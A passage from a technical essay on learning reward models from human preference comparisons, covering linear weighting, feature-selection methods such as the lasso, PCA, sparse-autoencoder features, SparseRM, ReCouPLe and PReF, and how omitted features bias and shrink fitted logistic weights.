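If 90% of the replies in one dataset are on topic, accuracy gets a weight of 0.9. If 10% of the replies in another dataset are on topic, it gets 0.1. The users' values are identical in both. (A Bradley–Terry fit gives somewhat different numbers, but they approach the same limits of 1 and 0 as x₂ becomes universal or disappears.)

If half the replies in each dataset are accurate, the weight on being on topic is 0.5 in both. An accurate reply that is off topic and an inaccurate one that is on topic are both worthless, but the weights from the first dataset score the accurate reply 0.4 higher, and those from the second score it 0.4 lower. The damage is limited because both sets of weights still rank a reply that is accurate and on topic first, but a developer who took 0.1 as the importance of accuracy would be badly wrong.

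The outcome is worse if value depends on a match. Let x₁ be 1 if a reply's headings use British spelling, and x₂ be 1 if its body text does. Suppose users only want the reply to be consistent, so the value is 1 when x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise. The effect of x₁ is now +1 when x₂ = 1 and −1 when x₂ = 0, so

w₁ = Pr(x₂ = 1) − Pr(x₂ = 0).

If each feature equals 1 in half of cases, both weights are exactly zero. Bradley–Terry also gives zero, because swapping British and American spelling throughout leaves every value unchanged but flips the sign of both weights. The fitted model therefore gives every reply the same score, even though x₁ and x₂ completely determine the value and the representation passes the equal-features test. More data wouldn't change this, because zero weights are the best linear fit.

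The weight on British headings would be 0.8 if 90% of the replies had British body text, and −0.8 if 10% did. The best weights for Brown's table also change with the proportion of people who are virtuous. When half are, the best weights are 4 on virtue and 0 on happiness, but when 90% are, the weight on happiness is 1.6.

Adding the product x₁·x₂ to φ solves the spelling problem. The value is then 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, so the two features that had zero weight in the smaller model have weights of −1 in the larger one. A feature's fitted weight therefore depends on the other features in φ and on the data used to fit it. It measures how much people care about that feature only if the linear form is right.

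### Preferences that are almost linear

In practice nobody expects exact linearity. A natural way to measure the departure from it is the worst-case error of the best weighted sum:

ε = min over w of max over X of |v(X) − w·φ(X)|.

If φ includes a constant, ε is 0.25 for the product example and 0.5 for the matching example, where the best weighted sum gives everything a value of 0.5.

Even when ε is small, a learner who uses the features may not end up with an option within about ε of the best. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, using an agent that walks down a binary tree. One state on the bottom level has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, so finding that state takes a number of attempts that is exponential in the depth of the tree. The search remained exponentially hard even when the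 agent had features that predict the value of every move to within a small error.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, reduced the argument to a single choice among k options:

1. One option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The learner can query an option to find out its exact value.
2. Give every option a random unit vector as its features. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so if d is at least 8·log(k)/ε² there are k such vectors whose inner products are all at most ε in size.
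3. Let w be the feature vector of the winning option. Then w·φ(X) is 1 for the winner and within ε of 0 for everything else, so the value is linear up to ε.
4. The features have nothing to do with which option wins. The learner still has to try the options one by one, and needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average.

With 4,096 features and ε = 0.2, this construction works for about 780 million options. Preference comparisons can't make the search much easier, since anyone who knows the exact values of two options can tell which is better.

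Putting a neural network on top of the features wouldn't help either. Linear functions are a special case of what a network can express, so Du and colleagues' lower bounds apply to networks too. They also point out that nearly all random choices of features produce a hard case, so the construction doesn't depend on an unusual φ.

Lattimore and colleagues also proved that a learner can find an option whose value is within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by querying at most 4d·log log d + 16 well-chosen options, however many there are. For ten features, this takes about 50 queries, and the option found may be up to 11ε worse than the best. For 4,096 features, it takes about 35,000 queries and the loss may reach 183ε, so ε would have to be below 0.001 to keep the loss under 0.2. The error in the choice is therefore closer to ε√d than to ε.

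More data doesn't remove this loss. When the learner chooses repeatedly and sees noisy rewards, the bound on its average loss per choice is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as √(d/n) over n choices, but the second stays of order ε√d, up to logarithms, no matter how many choices the learner makes.

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) gives what seems to be the right reading of the two results. When ε√d is small, the features must carry information about which options are good, but when it is large, features with no information could have achieved the same ε. For a value function with one winner among a million options, random 4,096-dimensional vectors achieve an ε of about 0.16. A developer who reports that preferences are linear in 4,096 activations to within 0.2 has therefore not yet shown that the activations help find good options.

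Ordinary tests of prediction don't reveal any of this. Lattimore and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the average squared error on new options from the same source as the training data is of order d/n + ε², where ε² isn't multiplied by d. So a reward model can predict held-out choices well and still be far off on the option a search selects. Both results are about worst cases. Real features could do much better than random ones, but showing that they do requires evidence about the particular φ.

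### Distance to an ideal point

A weighted sum has a more basic limitation, which is that it can never express "enough". If length has a positive weight, a longer reply is always better. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a different model, in which each person has an ideal point a in the space of features and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this model to language and image models. With squared distance, the value of an option is

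v(X) = −‖φ(X) − a‖² = 2a·φ(X) − ‖φ(X)‖² − ‖a‖².

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is a weighted sum of the features in φ(X) plus one extra feature, the squared length of the vector φ(X), which has a weight of −1. A representation with 4,096 features therefore needs only one more to make the value linear, compared with more than eight million for all the pairwise products. For the users who like replies of about 300 words, with length measured in hundreds of words, the value −(length − 3)² becomes 6·length − length² − 9.

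If every feature vector φ(X) has the same length, the extra feature cancels too, and the ideal-point model becomes an ordinary weighted sum with w = 2a. One of the two versions of PAL works this way, scoring a reply by the angle between its normalised features and an ideal direction that depends on the prompt. The model is linear for a given prompt, but the weights can change between prompts, so it can learn that users want long answers to some questions and short ones to others.

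The other version uses distance. Chen and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that ordinary distance between a model's activations matches human judgements of similarity, so they train a further network f on the activations and measure distance between its outputs. They report that small two-layer networks on top of existing representations were competitive with large reward models on datasets of summaries and images. This is decent evidence that the form is workable, but not that people's preferences follow distance in the original φ, because f, like the trained layers of a standard reward model, can reshape the space until it fits the comparisons.

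PAL's main purpose is to represent disagreement. In the distance version, each user's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share, so a new user needs only enough comparisons to fit K weights. Suppose length were the only feature, f left it unchanged, and the prototypes were 100 and 500 words. The model could represent a user who wants 300 words but not one who wants 700, because a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the prototypes. For a user with no data yet, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the users seen so far. If half of those users want 100 words and half want 500, the new user gets 300, which none of the earlier users wanted. Chen and colleagues also argue that current preference datasets hide much of this variety because the people who collected them gave annotators rigid rubrics.

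## How the important features are selected

Projection preserves the value of every option exactly when Pw = w. Otherwise, it drops the component u = w − Pw from the weights, which removes u·φ(X) from the value of an option X.

In the reply example, keeping only accuracy and length leaves u = (0, 0, 1). Reply A loses nothing and reply B loses 1, which reverses their order. If both replies had protected the colleague, both would have lost 1 and the gap between them would have stayed the same. So a comparison between X and Y shifts by u·(φ(X) − φ(Y)), and the size of this shift is at most

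‖w − Pw‖ × ‖(I − P)(φ(X) − φ(Y))‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The first factor is the weight that the projection discards. The second is how much the two options differ in the discarded directions. A selection is safe when the product is small compared with the gaps in value that matter.

A developer can't directly check whether Pw = w, because w is what the comparisons are meant to reveal. Selection methods therefore rely on a measurable stand-in for w, and they differ mainly in which stand-in they use.

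### Sparse regression

The most direct stand-in is an estimate of w itself. Sparse regression fits the weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero, then keeps the features whose weights survive. Its best-known form is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. As *Navigating Sparsities in High-Dimensional Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains, the lasso fits and selects at once by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the squared error. For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss takes the place of the squared error, and the developer minimises

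−(1/n) Σ log σ(w·(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|.

The input is a fixed φ and n comparisons, and the output is a short list of features with their weights. A larger λ gives a shorter list.

The absolute value in the lasso penalty produces the zeros. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the lasso for squared error moves every ordinary least-squares weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Suppose the least-squares weights for accuracy, length and privacy are 2.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A shift of 0.3 changes them to 1.8, 0 and 0.6, which correctly removes length. A shift of 1 changes them to 1.1, 0 and 0, which removes privacy as well.

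The size of a weight also depends on units. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words divides its weight by 100, which shrinks the penalty and makes the lasso much less likely to remove it. Analysts usually divide each feature by its standard deviation to avoid this, but then a feature that seldom varies gets a small weight even if people care about it a lot. If 99% of replies protect the colleague's privacy, the standard deviation of privacy is about 0.1, so rescaling reduces its true weight of 1 to 0.1. If accuracy has a true weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its rescaled weight is 0.4. A lasso that shifts each weight toward zero by 0.15 would then keep accuracy and drop privacy.

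For preference data, Yao and colleagues propose this penalised estimator because searching every set of k features is impractical (there are about 4 × 10²⁹ sets of ten features out of 4,096). They prove that, with d features in total and n comparisons, its error on the recorded pairs shrinks at least as fast as √(k·log d/n), and at least as fast as k·log d/n under a further condition on the comparisons. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 with k = 10 and d = 4,096 takes about 830,000 comparisons at the slower rate and 8,300 at the faster one. In their experiments on synthetic data and language-model alignment data, sparse estimators predicted choices more accurately than widely used baselines.

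A low error on the recorded pairs doesn't mean the lasso has picked the right features. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the lasso provably recovers the correct sparse structure only under certain assumptions. If every accurate reply in the data also cites a source and no inaccurate reply does, the lasso can put the weight on accuracy, put it on citations, or split it between them in any proportion without changing the error or the penalty.

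The assumption is demanding here because it requires φ to be complete, preferences to be linear in φ, and the weight to be on only a few of its *coordinates*. This is natural in an example from Yao and colleagues, where φ has one feature for every word in a large vocabulary and a reader's preference between articles depends on whether a few key words are present. It is less natural for the activations of a language model, which they also use. If two activations store (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, a person who puts a weight of 1 on x₁ alone has a weight of 0.71 on each activation. If the network spreads x₁ evenly over 4,096 activations, each has a weight of only about 0.016. The preference still depends only on x₁, but a method that looks for a few large weights won't find any.

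### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids the problem of coordinates by deriving its directions from the data. It computes the covariance matrix Σ of a set of feature vectors and finds the eigenvectors of Σ, which are at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the variance of the data along it. The developer keeps the few directions with the largest variance, without using any information about people's preferences.

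Suppose accuracy, length and privacy are uncorrelated across replies, so the principal components are the features themselves. Length, measured in hundreds of words, has a standard deviation of 3, and half the replies protect the colleague's privacy.

| | Weight | Variance | Share of feature variance | Contribution to variance in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 9 | 96.9% | 0 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 0.25 |
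| Accuracy | 2 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.16 |

The last column is the squared weight times the variance. Keeping only one component preserves length, which accounts for 97% of the variance in the features but none of the variance in what users value. Keeping two adds privacy but still drops accuracy, the feature with the largest weight. Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 wouldn't help, because all directions would then have the same variance.

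So PCA is safe only if the important directions are also the ones in which options vary most. We can't confirm this from the data on the options, because that data contains no information about w.

Decomposed Reward Models, the method in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, bring preferences in by applying PCA to the differences between replies. The procedure is:

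1. Run a fixed language model or reward model on each pair and compute z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).
2. Find the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these differences.
3. Treat each eigenvector as the weight vector of a separate reward model, or head, and keep the 100 with the largest variance.
4. For a new user, score every head on a few of that user's choices and average the heads, giving more weight to those with a lower loss.

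The labels matter much less in step 2 than one might expect from the recipe. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies turns z into −z but leaves the product zzᵀ unchanged, so the labels can affect the covariance matrix only through the average of z, which PCA subtracts. The resulting components mostly describe how paired replies differ, regardless of which reply was chosen.

The paper argues that PCA is linked to preference learning by approximating the Bradley–Terry objective for small scores. It calls the link approximate, but even that seems to overstate it. To second order, log σ(t) is −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8. For centred differences, the middle term averages to zero, so the objective becomes a constant minus wᵀΣw/8, where w is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance of the differences. Among weight vectors of length 1, the eigenvector with the *smallest* variance maximises this objective.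 Centring has removed the average difference between winners and losers, so any weights worsen the fit slightly, and they do so least in the direction where replies differ least. The derivation therefore gives no reason to keep the directions of largest variance, as PCA does.

The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers used 550,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter reward model as φ, with 2,048 features. The direction of largest variance alone was right on 73.5% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.3% for a head trained on the same data. On a second benchmark, which tests tastes such as humour and scientific rigour, the researchers adapted the sets of directions to each taste using five examples. The 100 principal directions scored 90.0%, and 100 random directions scored 84.8% or 77.1%, depending on how the researchers drew them. The trained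 head, which wasn't adapted, scored 71.4%. A good part of the improvement therefore came from having many directions to choose from, and PCA improved the score further.

The principal directions may also have done well because φ came from a model already trained on human preferences. This training could stretch the feature space along directions that affect the score, which would make variance a better guide to importance than it is in raw features. The principal directions still beat the trained head when φ was an ordinary instruction-tuned model, by 83.0% to 75.9% on RewardBench and by 79.6% to 74.6% on the second benchmark.

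Performance levelled off at about 100 heads, which suggests that the other 1,948 contribute little to these benchmarks. The researchers didn't examine those other heads, and they leave open whether the last 100 are mostly noise or contain "meaningful subtleties".

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse regression needs a representation in which only a few features matter, and a network's raw activations may not be one. A sparse autoencoder is a network used to look for a better representation by rewriting a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set.

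Let z be the activation vector at some layer. The encoder turns it into M feature activations, where M is much larger than the number of entries in z:

f = ReLU(W_e z + b_e).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild z as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁ to d_M, plus a constant:

ẑ = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + b_d.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the lasso's penalty, applied to the feature activations instead of the weights, and it leaves most activations at zero for any given text. Ideally, each direction then corresponds to one recognisable property. For example, a reply that withholds a colleague's details might activate a feature for discretion, along with a few dozen others.

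Autoencoders learn these features without preference labels, which is why *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) calls the method unsupervised. As a result, the features can miss properties that people care about. Suppose a property adds *a* times a direction to the activations z, where the direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The best feature activation for that property is *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is below λ/2. A property that barely changes z therefore disappears from the reconstruction, however much it matters to people.

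*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained autoencoder into a reward model, so that a developer can trace each score back to a small number of features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, go further and use preference data to choose among the features. Their method works as follows:

1. Feed each prompt with its preferred reply into a language model, and do the same with its rejected reply. Record the activation vector z at the last token of a middle or late layer.
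2. Run z through a pretrained autoencoder and note which features are active, meaning above zero.
3. For each feature, subtract how often it is active in rejected replies from how often it is active in preferred ones. Keep the 128 features with the highest difference and the 128 with the lowest.
4. Take the inner product of z with each of the 256 corresponding decoder directions.
5. Train a small neural network on these 256 numbers to score preferred replies above rejected ones.

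Step 4 computes Vᵀφ(X), the first part of the projection formula, where the columns of V are the decoder directions. If the directions are linearly independent, Vᵀφ(X) contains exactly the same information as Pφ(X). The network in step 5 has a hidden layer, so SparseRM doesn't assume that preferences are linear in the selected features. It still assumes completeness, because no network can recover a property that Pφ(X) lacks.

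Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on about 1,000 labelled pairs for each of three tasks, covering safety, resistance to adversarial prompts and truthfulness. With a 9-billion-parameter model, they also compared the selected directions with random ones and with the full activation vector:

| Accuracy (%) | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
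| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Full activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Keeping only the selected directions lowered the score by at most 0.3 points, so they retained nearly all the information that the small network could use on these tasks. But random directions came within three points, so these preferences must be easy to read from many parts of the activation space. The result is therefore weak evidence that the selection found the features people care about.

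Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to filter replies that the language model had generated, and trained the language model on the rest. On safety, it scored 79.9% with SparseRM, 78.7% with the full activations and 78.1% with no reward model. They attribute the advantage over full activations to better generalisation, because generated replies looked more like the training data in the 256-dimensional space. That may be right, but any projection that removes differences between two sets of replies makes them look more alike, whether or not those differences matter. The 1.2-point gap is also small, since each figure has a sampling error of over a point with 1,000 test pairs.

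Step 3 has a problem that more data won't fix. It examines each feature by itself, an approach that statisticians call screening. *Navigating Sparsities* describes a version that uses the correlation between each feature and the reward. Suppose the comparisons come in two equally common types:

- An accurate reply that exposes the colleague competes with an inaccurate one that doesn't. With weights of 2 and 1, the accurate reply is better by 1.
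- Two equally accurate replies differ only in privacy. The one that protects the colleague is better by 1.

The better reply lacks the privacy feature in the first type and has it in the second. Privacy therefore appears in exactly half of the preferred replies and half of the rejected ones, so its frequency difference is zero and SparseRM would discard it. A Bradley–Terry fit on the same data gets both weights right because it estimates them together. Running the lasso after screening, as *Navigating Sparsities* suggests, refines the list but can't restore the privacy feature.

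Selecting features by their difference in frequency also favours common properties. A feature that is active in 1% of rejected replies and never in preferred ones has a difference of only 0.01, even if it marks instructions for a serious crime. It would be left out if 128 style features each had a difference of 0.02.

### Directions from stated reasons

Another approach is to ask people why they prefer an option. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues do this in ReCouPLe, a method for robots. In their example, someone wants a robot to pick up a box that is big enough for toys, and in every comparison the big box is red and the small one is blue. The choices fit "prefers big" and "prefers red" equally well, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that the person is choosing by size.

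Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, turn that sentence into a direction. A fixed language encoder maps the reason to a vector ψ and the task description to a vector θ. A trainable encoder maps what the robot did to a vector φ of the same size, and the reward is φ·θ. (The weights are therefore fixed and the features adapt, the reverse of the usual arrangement.) The method then splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

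φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The first part is the projection Pφ with a single important direction, and each comparison supplies its own. Training has three goals:

- The part of the reward from φ∥ should predict the choice by itself, under the Bradley–Terry model.
- The part from φ⊥ should not explain the choice. In the strict version of ReCouPLe, it should be equal for the two options. In the looser version, it only has to favour the chosen option by less than the part from φ∥ does.
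- The part from φ∥ should not grow to make up nearly all of the reward.

ReCouPLe keeps the remainder rather than deleting it, but stops it from explaining the current comparison. A feature that is irrelevant to one choice can still matter in another if someone gives it as the reason.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour within a task. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, a Bradley–Terry model trained on picking and placing tasks was right on 60% of picking pairs and 82% of placing pairs. The strict version of ReCouPLe was right on 82% and 94%. Its average accuracy across the two tasks was 87% with the second training goal and 73% without it. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy on picking was still 78%.

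These reasons were correct by design, because the researchers attached "the cube is larger" to every comparison. In a second set of tasks, they drew reasons at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Δⱼ), where Δⱼ is the amount that feature j adds to the winner's lead. In the reply example, B gains 1 over A from privacy, gains nothing from length and loses 0.4 on accuracy. A user simulated this way would give privacy as the reason 62% of the time, length 23% and accuracy 15%. Some of the reasons were therefore bad, but the method's accuracy on a task it hadn't trained on still rose from 55% to 66% with the strict version and 63% with the looser one.

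Hwang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain. Real people's reasons could also be wrong more systematically. A user might always say "it's more accurate" because that sounds respectable, even when privacy also influenced the choice. The strict version would then train the reward to ignore the difference in privacy. The method assumes that people can and do name what matters to them, and that the language encoder gives each reason a suitable direction.

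Wojtowicz and colleagues' domain projection also starts from reasons, but a language model supplies them, and the same ten dimensions then apply to every choice. Domain projection would lose any property outside those ten, but in ReCouPLe such a property could still shape the reward even if a person mentioned it only once.

### Features that users share

So far the important subspace has come from the options or from a single set of preferences. It can also come from many people's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that user i values an option at

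rᵢ(X) = λᵢ·φ(X),

where φ contains J features that all users share and λᵢ is that user's own weight vector. They learn both from comparisons with user labels, in a method they call PReF:

1. Arrange the choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first reply and 0 otherwise.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the J patterns that best reproduce the matrix. This is close to PCA on the choices instead of the replies.
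3. Use the result as a starting point, then train a neural network for φ and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. For a new user, freeze φ, ask 10 to 20 questions and fit only λ by logistic regression.

Length could no longer win a place just by varying a lot. If it affects nobody's choices, it produces no pattern in the matrix.

The individual features have no fixed meaning, because multiplying φ by any invertible matrix and adjusting the users' weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The method therefore learns a subspace, and it can describe a new user only within that subspace.

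Suppose the training users all weight accuracy and privacy in the ratio 2 to 1, and differ only in how long they like replies to be. Two features then explain all their choices perfectly: length, and the sum 2·accuracy + privacy. A new user, who cares only about privacy, compares an accurate reply that reveals a colleague's private information with an equally long, inaccurate one that doesn't. A positive weight on the sum ranks the accurate reply first, which is wrong for her. A negative weight ranks the less private reply first whenever two replies are equally accurate and equally long. No weights fit her, even though privacy affected the choices of every user in the training data. A property gets its own direction only if people differ in how they trade it off against the others.

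Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices used to fit their feature weights and 15 more between a personalised reply and GPT-4o's default reply. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features came from simulated users played by a language model, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length. The result shows that tastes along such dimensions are real and useful, but not how much of the volunteers' preferences lay outside them.

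In a separate test on a larger dataset, using more than six features brought diminishing returns. The test used 40 answers per user, so this could reflect how many weights 40 answers can determine as well as how many features people care about. Most existing datasets don't have several users judging the same pair, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to rely largely on simulated judgements.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose the same form of model and analyse how much data it needs. With m raters who each judge n pairs, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and true error grows as

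√((V₁/n + V₂)/m),

where V₁ is how much the error varies within one rater's judgements and V₂ is how much it varies between raters. More judgements per rater shrink only V₁/n, so with few raters a floor of about √(V₂/m) remains. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, collecting 10,000 judgements from 10,000 raters instead of ten makes this term about 22 times smaller.

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and hid these properties from the models. After ten examples from a new user, the model with shared features predicted about 70% of that user's choices. They also trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices, ignoring who made each one. Refitting this model's last layer to each new user did no better than leaving it unchanged, because it hadn't learned the features on which people disagree.

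### What counts as important

Each method measures importance differently, so each can drop a property like privacy in a different way, even if the original φ contains it.

| Method | Measure of importance | How privacy could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression | Size of the fitted weight | The penalty is larger than its weight, or its weight is spread over many coordinates |
| Principal components | Variance | Replies seldom differ in privacy |
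| SparseRM | Difference in frequency between preferred and rejected replies | Leaks are rare, or they tend to come with accuracy |
| ReCouPLe | Match with the stated reason | People don't mention it |
| PReF and similar models | Variation in choices that users share | No training user trades it off differently from the others |

The selection methods differ most on rare properties. If one reply in 1,000 exposes someone's personal details, privacy has a variance of about 0.001. Its frequency difference in SparseRM is at most 0.002, and rescaling reduces its weight in the lasso from 1 to about 0.03. In PReF, it affects only a handful of columns in the matrix of choices. Privacy can still be selected from people's stated reasons, because someone who sees a single leak can say that they object to it.

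Dropping a property like privacy does little damage while leaks are rare, because most pairs of replies don't differ in it and the second factor in the bound is usually zero. But this holds only for replies like those in the data. The discarded weight doesn't change, so the full error appears whenever a system has to choose between a reply that leaks and one that doesn't. All of these methods can select only features that φ already contains. If φ lacks privacy, correlated features can take over its weight and look important.

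## How a missing feature distorts the weights and the selection

When correlated features take over the weight of one that φ lacks, statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias.

### Where the missing weight goes

Take the assistant's replies again, with true weights of 2 for accuracy, 0 for length (in hundreds of words) and 1 for privacy. Let privacy now be a graded score instead of a yes or no, and write Δ for the difference between the two replies in a pair. The difference in value is

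Δvalue = 2·Δaccuracy + 0·Δlength + 1·Δprivacy.

Suppose longer replies tend to give away more about the colleague. Every extra hundred words goes with an average drop of 0.5 in privacy, and accuracy has no bearing on it. Then

Δprivacy = −0.5·Δlength + r,

where r is the leftover variation in privacy that accuracy and length don't predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives

Δvalue = 2·Δaccuracy − 0.5·Δlength + r.

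A system without privacy in φ will therefore give length a weight of −0.5, although users don't mind length at all. In general,

fitted weight = true weight + (omitted feature's weight × its slope on the included feature).

The slope comes from regressing the omitted feature's differences on the differences of all the included features together, so it holds the other included features fixed. The bias is zero if people don't care about the omitted feature or if that feature doesn't vary with the included one.

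### False selection and false exclusion

A method that selects features by their fitted weights will now wrongly keep length, because −0.5 is a sizeable weight. The resulting score penalises long replies even when they reveal nothing. A robot makes the same kind of mistake when someone pushes it away from an object it has no feature for, and it attributes the push to the features it does have.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose the feature is directness instead of length, and users like it, with a true weight of 0.5. If direct replies tend to name people, so that privacy again falls by 0.5 per unit of directness, the fitted weight on directness is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the method discards a feature that people care about. If the true weight were 0.3, the fitted weight would be −0.2, and the system would penalise something users like.

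Dropping directness does no harm on pairs like those in the data, because users lose as much in privacy, on average, as they gain from a more direct reply. But if the developer later notices that privacy is missing and adds it to the shortened list, directness becomes the omitted feature, and the weight on privacy includes part of the effect of directness. If Δdirectness and r both have a variance of 1, that weight is 0.8 instead of 1. So the developer has to go back to the full list and select features again.

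### Logistic weights also shrink

Omitting r distorts the weights because people report choices rather than the value of each reply. If they reported values, r would only add noise, and ordinary regression would still find 2 and −0.5. When accuracy and length put one reply ahead by 2 and r is always zero, σ(2), or 88% of users, choose that reply. If r is instead +1 in half of these pairs and −1 in the other half, the lead is 3 or 1, and the shares are 95% and 73%, which average 84%. The average is lower because the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows, so raising the lead to 3 adds fewer users than lowering it to 1 removes. The lead therefore looks smaller than 2, and the fitted weights shrink.

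If the leftover variation in value is independent of the included features and roughly normal, with variance s², every weight shrinks by a factor of about

1 / √(1 + π·s²/8).

With s² = 1 the factor is 0.85.

| | True weight | After omitted-variable bias | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 2 | 1.69 |
| Length | 0 | −0.5 | −0.42 |
| Directness (in place of length) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

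*Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) derives a formula that combines the bias and the shrinkage for any number of normally distributed features. It uses a constant of 0.346 instead of the π/8 (0.393) in the formula above, because it approximates the logistic curve slightly differently. This changes the factor from 0.85 to 0.86.

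They checked the formula by simulating clinical trials with two million patients. In one case, the treatment had a true effect of 0.5 and the analysis left out a patient characteristic with a weight of 2. The formula predicted an estimate of 0.350, and the simulation gave 0.347. Random assignment had made the treatment unrelated to the missing characteristic, so there was no omitted-variable bias in the sense above, but the estimate was still about 30% too low. Likewise, a developer who varied the length of replies independently of their privacy would get the right weight of 0 for length, but the weight for accuracy would still be below 2.

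*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) attributes the shrinkage to scale. A logistic model fixes the amount of noise in people's choices, so when omitting a feature adds noise, the remaining weights shrink. In the paper's simulations of how people choose ties in a social network, dropping an unrelated predictor lowered all the structural coefficients by roughly the same proportion.

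All the weights shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of replies doesn't change, but the selection of features can. If the developer keeps only features with weights above 0.3, a feature with a true weight of 0.35 now falls just short. Comparisons between datasets also become unreliable. If the leftover variance is 4 in another set of replies, the weight on accuracy there is about 1.25, and the developer could easily conclude that those users care less about accuracy. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) calls this non-collapsibility, meaning that the definition of the quantity we are estimating depends on which other variables the analysis includes.

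Shrinkage can also more than cancel the upward bias from a missing good, leaving a feature that rises with that good with too little weight. Suppose privacy is missing and rises by 0.2 per unit of accuracy. The bias raises the weight on accuracy from 2 to 2.2, and shrinkage then lowers it to 1.86. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a study of young people's smoking and drinking. A taste for risk could raise both, but the estimated effect of alcohol on smoking could still be lower than the true one.

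### More data leads to the same wrong weights

None of this is a problem of sample size. Yoneoka, Henmi and colleagues (2015), in *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates*, use a general result that goes back to the econometrician Halbert White. As the data grow, the weights of a misspecified logistic model settle on fixed values w* that satisfy

average of [choice − σ(w*·Δφ)]·Δφ = 0,

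where "choice" is 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 otherwise. In other words, the fit stops moving once its prediction errors are uncorrelated with every included feature. With privacy missing, this happens when length has a weight of about −0.42. Moving the weight back towards its true value of 0 would make the predictions worse.

Matthews and Badi call these limits the "least false values". A model with these weights is still wrong, but no other weights on the included features give the recorded choices a higher average log probability. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would shrink the standard error by a factor of ten, but the estimate would stay around −0.42, so the developer would become far more certain that length matters.

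The closest wrong model depends on the replies in the data as well as on the users. If privacy rose by 0.5 per hundred words instead, the same users would appear to like long replies, with a weight of +0.42 on length.

Yoneoka and colleagues wanted to combine published stroke models that used different sets of patient characteristics. They warn against treating a characteristic that a study left out as having a weight of zero, because the meaning of the other weights depends on which characteristics the study included. The same caution applies to averaging or comparing reward models with different features. Yoneoka and colleagues can correct for the bias caused by omitted characteristics, but only with at least one dataset that records them. A developer who has never thought of privacy as a feature doesn't have a dataset that records it.

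### Why the usual test doesn't catch it

Developers normally check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts choices that weren't used to train it. If those choices come from the same source as the training data, length is still a good guide to privacy, and the model predicts them well.

Suppose Δaccuracy, Δlength and r are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 1, so that each accounts for a third of the variance in Δvalue. The table gives the share of pairs in which each of two models picks the better reply. Both omit privacy, but one uses the fitted weights for accuracy and length and the other uses the true weights.

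| Change in privacy per hundred words, in the test pairs | Fitted weights (2, −0.5) | True weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as in training | 80% | 70% |
| 0 | 67% | 75% |
| +0.5 | 50% | 70% |

The model with the wrong weights scores ten points higher on an ordinary held-out test. A developer who chose between the two models by that score would pick the one that does no better than chance once the correlation reverses.

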